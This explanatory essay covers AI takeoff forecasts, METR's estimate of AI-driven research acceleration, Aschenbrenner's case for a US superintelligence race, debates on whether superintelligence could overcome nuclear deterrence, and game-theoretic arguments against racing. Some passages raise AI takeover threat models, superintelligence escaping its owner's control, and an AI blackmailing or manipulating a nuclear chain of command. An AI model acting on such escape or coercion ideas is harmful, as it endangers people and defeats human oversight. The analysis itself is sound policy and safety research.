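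In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

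In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Forecasts of when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates whether they were based on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, the speed-up programmers get from it, or AI companies' revenue. The three forecasts were less independent than they look, because each relied on the same few people's guesses about its inputs. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China would by then be merging its AI companies' research into one national effort.

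In the latest revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast among them, a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They now want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align such a system.

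The November forecast differed from the August model mainly because of a single report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The report implied a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and even the most aggressive version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of that by November. This is strong evidence that the August model was wrong, but weaker evidence that the November forecast is right, because the forecasters could not determine why the earlier model had failed.

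### The growth equation behind the forecasts

Forecasts of this kind usually rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = k × L^a × A^(1−b)

In the AI version, A is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a given amount of computing can do. L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponent a measures the returns to labour, and is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

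With a fixed number of human researchers and b above zero, growth is slower than exponential. AI changes this by supplying the labour itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so L grows in proportion to A and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k × A^(1+a−b)

Progress now speeds up only if a exceeds b. Suppose that a is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

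| b | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13% shorter | 70 months | 3.4 months |
| 1 | The same | 120 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 19% longer | 295 months | 57 months |

At b = 0.8, each doubling is so much shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into about 93 months. At b = 1.25, the same automated workforce takes almost 25 years to complete ten doublings. Bostrom's best-known curve corresponds to b = 0, where ideas never get harder to find.

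Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find shows that b is above zero. To rule out an explosion, it would have to show that b is at least as large as a. Attempts to measure this in past research have given mixed results. Some are compatible with an explosion, but differences as small as those in the table are well within the measurement error.

The equation also describes growth in the number of automated researchers, not in their intelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord points this out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and suggests the name "labour explosion", since greater efficiency lets a company run more of these researchers without making them smarter. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more effective.

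### Whether computing power would hold it back

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and chip factories cannot double their output every few weeks. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a company with a million automated researchers will have most of them waiting for computing time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) reduce this dispute to one number, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing in AI research, written σ. Labour can largely make up for missing computing if σ is above 1, for instance because better-chosen small experiments replace large ones, but not if σ is below 1. Suppose labour and computing start out equally important, and labour then grows a thousandfold while computing stays the same. Effective research effort rises about 266-fold if σ is 2 and about 32-fold if σ is 1. If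 σ is 0.5, it rises only about twofold, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that a exceeds b. If σ is below 1, it requires b to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed staff of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

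They estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade. If companies responded by using far more computing per employee, that suggests computing can easily substitute for researchers.

The answer depended entirely on how they measured computing. In the baseline version they counted the raw amount, and σ was 2.58, so a software-only explosion is possible. In the other version they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even as computing became cheaper. In this version σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically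 indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour produces no progress without extra frontier experiments.

The study shows what the disagreement depends on, but neither estimate is reliable enough to settle it. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds constant the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship the frontier version tries to measure. They concede that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The baseline version has better data, but adding the size of training runs changed its answer, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff.

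### Why the curve would not reach infinity

An equation that gives infinite capability after 93 months must become inaccurate before then, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes otherwise. He asks what a real research process would need in order to follow such a curve even approximately.

Part of his answer is that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date. If the rate of progress is proportional to A × log A, for example, capability grows as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but it is finite at every date. The usual equation excludes this possibility because it allows only powers of A, and any power above 1 produces a vertical asymptote, a date at which capability goes to infinity.

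Ord's more practical result concerns the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build. If each generation takes three months, 93 months contain 31 generations. Even if the improvement factor grows with each generation, 31 finite improvements still produce a finite total. If instead every generation brings the same modest gain but takes half as long as the one before (three months, then six weeks, then three weeks), infinitely many generations would fit into six months. A vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to approach zero, and Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the generation time.

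A training run for a frontier model takes weeks or months, which makes a literal asymptote very unlikely. But in the example with b = 0.8, doublings take longer than a month until the software is about 260,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a minimum generation time of a month might not slow anything down until then. This minimum matters more for takeoffs that last days or weeks. In its August revision, the AI Futures Project also accounted for the training needed to turn better algorithms into a better AI system, and its model then produced a somewhat slower takeoff and fewer very fast ones.

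### Evidence from 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report that changed so many forecasts. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the speed-up attributed to AI is 1.7, the figure that surprised the forecasters. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

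METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The public evidence is weaker. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the finding, but notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic had not released.

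Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Overall capability depends on training compute as well as software, so doubling the pace through software alone requires software to improve two to three times as fast. Software improvements in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two are similarly important and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, labour must have increased by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find after months of faster progress, which brings Cotra's rough estimate of today's increase in labour to tenfold.

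Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is close. But in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. Cotra's estimate also depends on σ. If σ were well below 1, even an unlimited increase in labour might not double progress, so METR's finding is some evidence against a severe computing bottleneck. It would be better evidence if the public knew how much computing Anthropic had added for experiments.

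The finding doesn't show that a exceeds b, because a large one-off addition of labour causes a burst of progress even when b is larger. The burst then fades as ideas get harder to find. A better test would be whether progress at Anthropic keeps accelerating through 2027.

METR's tests of released models show rapid progress, but the models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, and judgment is where the forecasts most need evidence. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time. The original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update added much longer tasks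 and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

This kind of judgment separates a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher. However, the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas. Those tasks also had checkable answers. AI may judge research well only where people can already check the answers, which is also where developers can most easily train it.

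According to Bot Mutiny, METR found a limit inside Anthropic too, where AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers did describe "signs of life" that suggested it soon might. If that finding is right, the acceleration so far has come largely from AI working under people's direction.

Researchers were divided before this evidence appeared. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Company researchers see more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so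 the split doesn't show who is right. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because the interviewers looked for authors who had written about it and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part.

People outside the AI Futures Project have also reconsidered their forecasts since METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Many sceptics remain. The new forecasts are weaker evidence together than their number suggests, because many of the forecasters were responding to the same report, and outsiders cannot see most of its key evidence.

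### How long a leader would stay ahead

In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months means a large gap in capability. When OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027, a rival on the same path but three months behind has a superhuman AI researcher. A rival six months behind has a superhuman coder, and one nine months behind has only just built one. OpenBrain is then doing research 2,000 times as fast as people could, compared with 5 to 25 times for the rival six months behind.

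The growth equation can give much smaller margins. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a seven-month lead initially means software about 1.5 times as efficient. By the time the leader's software has improved 1,024-fold, it is 3.7 times as efficient as the follower's if b is 0.8, still 1.5 times as efficient if b is 1, and only 8% more efficient if b is 1.25. After a millionfold improvement, it is more than 50 times as efficient if b is 0.8. The same lead could therefore be overwhelming or trivial depending on b, which nobody has measured well.

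All these figures hold only if both sides follow the same curve. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The difference between METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers could be an early sign of this. However, METR offers more ordinary explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

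If computing is the bottleneck, whoever has the most chips leads, and better software adds little to that lead. A rival with more chips could overtake a company that automated its research first. A leader that also had the most chips would keep its advantage until others built or bought as many, which could take years. The argument over σ therefore affects whether a government should worry more about algorithms or hardware.

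Theft could end a software lead much sooner. Lifland and his co-authors think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the finished model. Whoever stole the finished model would immediately catch up in software but would still need chips to run many copies. Slow adoption of AI would also give rivals more time to respond before a software lead became a lead in other areas.

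A leader might also be hard to identify. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use, mostly because releasing it would help competitors and because computing is scarce. Rivals and regulators who could test only released models would then underestimate the leader, and they would underestimate it more the faster it was improving.

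## Situational Awareness and the case for a national race

In June 2024, ten months before *AI 2027* appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that based a national policy on the expectation of a fast takeoff. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI much smarter than people. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he responded to his dismissal by founding an investment fund for AGI, which he launched alongside the essays. He argued that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate every other, so the United States had to win the race and its government had to take charge. Lawfare pointed out that he was raising millions of dollars on the same thesis. This gave him an interest both in persuading investors and in being right.

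### The argument step by step

Aschenbrenner's argument has six premises.

1. Superintelligence would arrive soon after AGI. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". AI that could do an AI researcher's job would then take over the research, and he expected systems "vastly smarter than humans" by the end of the decade.

2. Its owner would have decisive military superiority. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he estimated that a lead of one to three years could be enough, and that a few months might do if the takeoff was fast.

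3. China could win. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might build larger data centres, and it could steal American algorithms.

4. Victory for a dictatorship would be a disaster, and perhaps a permanent one. Obedient robot soldiers and police would remove the risk of a coup or revolt, and AI could check every citizen for dissent.

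5. A close race would be dangerous whoever won it. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months in the middle of the takeoff to make sure it could control its AI. With a two-month lead, it would have no time to spare.

6. Private companies could not keep such a system secret and should not command it. Aschenbrenner thought a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the US government.

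Aschenbrenner concluded from these premises, in *IV. The Project*, that the government would have to run the work. He imagined a joint venture with the AI and cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He presented this mainly as a prediction. He wasn't confident that a government project would be competent, but thought startups would be worse.

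Aschenbrenner dismissed an early treaty with China as fanciful because, if a few months' lead would be decisive, either side could win by secretly breaking it. He proposed that the United States offer China a deal once an American victory was certain. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

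Aschenbrenner argued that the laboratories had to tighten security first. *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes between a model's weights, a large file that a spy could copy, and the methods for training it, some of which a researcher could explain in a conversation. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks, research staff working in rooms built for classified material, strict vetting, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. Companies resist such measures because they slow research. He replied that if security slowed research by 10%, America would keep a lead based on the remaining 90% of its speed, whereas theft would leave it with no lead.

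A thorough lockdown might take longer than the race allows. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which builds on the essays, warns that parts from existing suppliers could give China hidden access to the data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years. The argument also relies on the same lead both to win the race and to allow time for safety work. The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American models were seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of that lead.

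### Which forecasts have come true

Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms made AI about three times as efficient each year, which compounds to a 100,000-fold gain in a decade. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculated that the computers of 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. He thought these automated researchers could make a decade's worth of improvements in a year or less. This assumes that roughly a million times as much research effort would make progress only ten times as fast, which leaves a lot of room for bottlenecks. *AI 2027* assumed a larger, 25-fold speed-up from its superhuman AI researcher.

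Aschenbrenner considered the shortage of computing for experiments the most serious bottleneck, but he argued that automated researchers would waste much less computing. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that they could save between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the computing on most projects by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. The best counterargument he had heard, from his friend James Bradbury, was that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies, which suggests that extra labour alone doesn't achieve much. METR estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. That is far below the tenfold speed-up Aschenbrenner predicted, but he did not expect that speed-up until about 2028.

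| Forecast from June 2024 | Expected | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Came true, most clearly in mathematics |
| AGI | 2027 | Not yet due, and there is no agreed test |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Well under way |
| Key American breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2026 | Unknown, since a successful theft would probably stay secret |
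| Washington asks if it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–27 | Came true early, in November 2024 |
| The leading companies merge into a government project | Late 2026–28 | Not so far; they are still separate companies |

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts up to May 2026 and found those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. The essays argue from technical trends to a claim about what governments will do. Good forecasts of computing power are some evidence for the first premise, but little evidence about whether a state could use superintelligence to control its rivals.

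### From the essays to US policy

People in both government and the technology industry read the essays. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* credits them with much of the attention policy researchers now give to decisive advantage, and notes that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essays.

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a national race. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 members voted for the report. The similarity doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission, because the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for anyone who wants a crash programme.

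The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second part is as strict as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all". A reader could therefore take the recommendation as a call either to match people or to build something close to superintelligence.

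The commission also asked for much less than Aschenbrenner's Project. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating to give them national priority for supplies. Neither action would secure the laboratories, put the government in command or reserve time for safety, so the commission backed the race without most of the safeguards that Aschenbrenner thought made it survivable. In *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Axios asked commissioner Michael Kuiken what the project would involve. He said that it was critical for the United States to move first, that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

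In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. They would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported them. Eventually even their worst adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete. This resembles the deal Aschenbrenner proposed with China, but Amodei did not ask for a single government project.

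The Trump administration then adopted the language of a race, titling its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In November 2025, the president launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, in an order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The administration's policies followed Aschenbrenner's reasoning less closely than its language did. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. A government that thought a few months' lead could decide who controls the world would have a strong reason to tighten export controls.

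### Whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and between 20,000 and 50,000 Iraqis died. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to devastate the attacker. *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence would probably overcome this deterrent too.

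The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army, so the state's safety no longer depends on its size or wealth. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Superintelligence could undo this only by making possible either a first strike that destroyed a rival's whole arsenal or a nearly perfect defence.

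Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expressed a similar view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025. They considered three routes: finding and destroying the weapons, cutting the command networks, and shooting down the missiles.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. AI might combine readings from thousands of sensors and underwater drones to pick out traces that people would miss. But the search area is tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are very quiet compared with their surroundings. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they can't detect each other. Defenders can make the search harder by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines from decoys. Fearon passes on a suggestion that states could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal,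 where enemy submarine hunters could not follow.

The attacker also has to destroy every submarine at once. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%. For a 99% chance overall, it would need a 99.9% chance against each. One survivor could carry as many as 200 warheads. The chances might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection could expose the whole fleet. But the attacker would then be risking its cities on a single method it had never tried in a war.

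Missile launchers on trucks are easier to find than submarines. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is good at finding patterns in such data. AI could shrink the area to search, and to attack, by orders of magnitude. Defenders can respond cheaply by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers and driving faster. They could also attack satellites in a crisis. Better tracking is a greater threat to a state that relies mainly on truck-mounted launchers than to one that also has submarines.

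A cyberattack may be the most plausible way to stop retaliation. A command bunker 700 metres underground is safe from better-aimed missiles, but the networks that connect it to the weapons are more exposed. Fearon proposes isolating those systems more rigorously from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. He adds that an outage would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

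Fearon is less convincing here than on submarines. Isolation has failed before. *Lock Down the Labs* lists, among other feats of espionage, the infiltration of an atomic weapons programme that had no outside connection. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in the chain of command. He calls this "mind control" and suggests that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries. But blackmail is an ordinary tool of spies, and an AI would only need to be very good at it. Even so, it would have to succeed against enough people at once, without any of them raising the alarm.

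On missile defence, Aschenbrenner points to an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 weapons. If the other 1% had carried nuclear warheads, about three would have got through. He also imagines robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon replies that attackers can add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid missiles altogether. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

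All these countermeasures take time, and speed is the best argument for Aschenbrenner's position. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. Winter-Levy accepts that a rival would be vulnerable if AI progress turned into military advantage faster than the rival could adapt. The rival could easily see some preparations, such as filling the ocean with sensors or building thousands of interceptors. It would have more trouble detecting better analysis of intelligence that the other state already collects, so it might not know that it had to respond.

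Several things reduce this danger. Netting, decoys and paper codes don't require advanced AI, so a worried state could start on them years before a takeoff. A military would also need time to test a new technology and change its plans, even if the technology arrived overnight. Finally, a leader would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons, trusting that an AI system had located every target. No one could test this in advance, and a plan with a 95% chance of success would still carry a 5% chance of nuclear retaliation.

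Fearon also objects to arguments that assume superintelligence could do anything physics allows. If it could, no defence would work against it, but racing to build it would make little sense, because no country could trust its own government with that much power. The sensible policy would be to stop everyone from building it.

### How likely a decisive advantage is

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* puts the chance that a country which alone developed ASI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at more than 50%. A commenter on the post who had studied the question put it at under 10%. The commenter thought that almost none of the proposed military abilities would reliably remove a second strike or guarantee victory, that it would be very hard for an AI to surpass the best human hackers, and that drone swarms could meet effective defences. Neither showed a calculation,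 so the numbers are best read as summaries of opinion. The doubt about hacking also fits poorly with a definition of ASI as far better than people in virtually all domains. The doubts about second strikes and drones are compatible with that definition because they concern physical obstacles and what opponents would do.

The two estimates also seem to cover different things. The reader's reasons are all military, whereas Delaney includes the possibility that one country's economy would outgrow the rest of the world, which would require no disarming strike. Aschenbrenner thought growth could reach tens of percent a year. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would match the rest of the world combined in a little under five years and be ten times as large in about fifteen. At 10% a year, it would need almost 17 years to match the others.

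A country that rich could outspend all its rivals together on research, weapons and aid, and set the terms on which others used its technology. It could dominate most of what states compete over without going to war. But the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, as Winter-Levy points out, and the United States still can't force Russia to give way on what Russia cares about most. Wealth and better technology also failed to bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban. An economic lead would therefore give a country great influence, but probably not the ability to conquer a nuclear power or replace its government. That lead would count as a decisive advantage only if a country can dominate a rival without being able to overthrow it.

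If nuclear deterrence survives, it protects the United States as well. American weapons would still deter an invasion if China built superintelligence first, so losing the race would not mean conquest. China could still gain a great deal of power over trade and over countries without nuclear weapons, and might win a conventional war over Taiwan. That is a good reason to want a lead, but it doesn't justify taking as many risks with safety as the survival of the free world would.

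The fear of permanent dictatorship doesn't depend on a disarming strike either, since AI police could keep a ruler in power at home. But a dictatorship could build such a police force even if it came second in the race. Aschenbrenner's deal, in which the United States promises not to interfere in its rivals' affairs, would do little to prevent this. So an American victory would do more to protect people in other countries from Chinese rule than to protect people in China.

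Even a mistaken belief in decisive advantage could lead to war. Delaney argues that a country about to gain such power can't credibly promise not to abuse it, because nobody could punish it later for breaking that promise. A rival might therefore attack first. The reader who put the chance of an advantage below 10% expected governments to be just as sceptical and to see no reason for war. Another reader thought that ASI would look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread too gradually to cause alarm. A public race to build a decisive weapon would make both outcomes less likely. Aschenbrenner expected a strong temptation to disable a rival's data centres before it pulled ahead. That temptation depends on what the rival's enemies believe superintelligence can do, even if it could never actually find their submarines.

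## The "Manhattan Trap" paper and the case that racing defeats itself

A month after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Katzke and Futerman defined superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They granted the main assumptions of those who want to race: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this, and care most about their own survival. They took no position on when superintelligence will arrive or how likely people are to lose control of it. They argued that if superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, it is also powerful enough to make the race a bad idea for the winner.

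The argument therefore works only against people who accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive has much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from ordinary technological competition with China, which they think could continue.

### Three dangers for the winner

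A state that expects a rival to disarm it has a reason to attack first. It might try a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race without this risk. China might not realise what was at stake, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but electricity use, construction and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either. It could stop spies from stealing the American work and erasing the lead, but it would leave force as the rival's main remaining option.

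Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a rival would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over what looks like harmless business. They think the risk would be much greater if the rival could see an intelligence explosion under way. The United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to avoid permanent subordination.

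The racers' assumptions make loss of control more harmful, because a system that can defeat every foreign military can also defeat its owner's. They also make it more likely, because a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. The claim about harm follows almost directly from the premise, but the claim about likelihood is weaker, since an AI might gain a decisive advantage from one offensive ability without a fast takeoff, as Sotala argued. Katzke and Futerman reply that if a state pulled ahead slowly, its rivals would have time to copy the work or intervene.

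Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add a reason why speed hurts safety research even if that research depends on having advanced models to study. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them.

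The remaining danger is domestic. Whoever controlled a system stronger than any army could also overpower Congress, the courts and the police, so winning the race might end the American democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman describe the three dangers as successive barriers but don't estimate the chance of getting past each one. If that chance were 80% for the United States, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 51%.

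### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Two countries may race even if both know it is dangerous. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. The tables below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff and the second is China's.

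Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only difference is whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. In the trust dilemma, the right choice depends on p, the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). These are equal when p is 50%, so restraint is the better choice only when p is higher than that. At 70%, restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. At 30%, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3.

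(The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* seems to contain a slip. Read in the usual way, with the row player's number first, it makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, which is neither dilemma. With the two numbers in each cell swapped, it is a trust dilemma in which restraint pays if the rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back.)

A danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma only if a country would face it even when racing alone. Suppose a superintelligence might escape control and harm both countries, whoever built it. Every payoff in the first table then falls except the one for mutual restraint. If they fall by more than one point, racing alone is no longer the best outcome, and the game becomes a trust dilemma. The greater the danger, the less confidence each side needs in the other. But if the danger comes only from rivals cutting corners to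 beat each other, it lowers only the payoff for mutual racing. Each side would still do better to race, as long as losing the race would be worse than mutual racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and revise it in three steps. The last column below shows how likely the rival must be to hold back for restraint to be the better choice.

| Consideration added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Rival's restraint needed |
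|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the case for racing) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| A race raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Restraint never pays |
| The winner may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A tie at 100% |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

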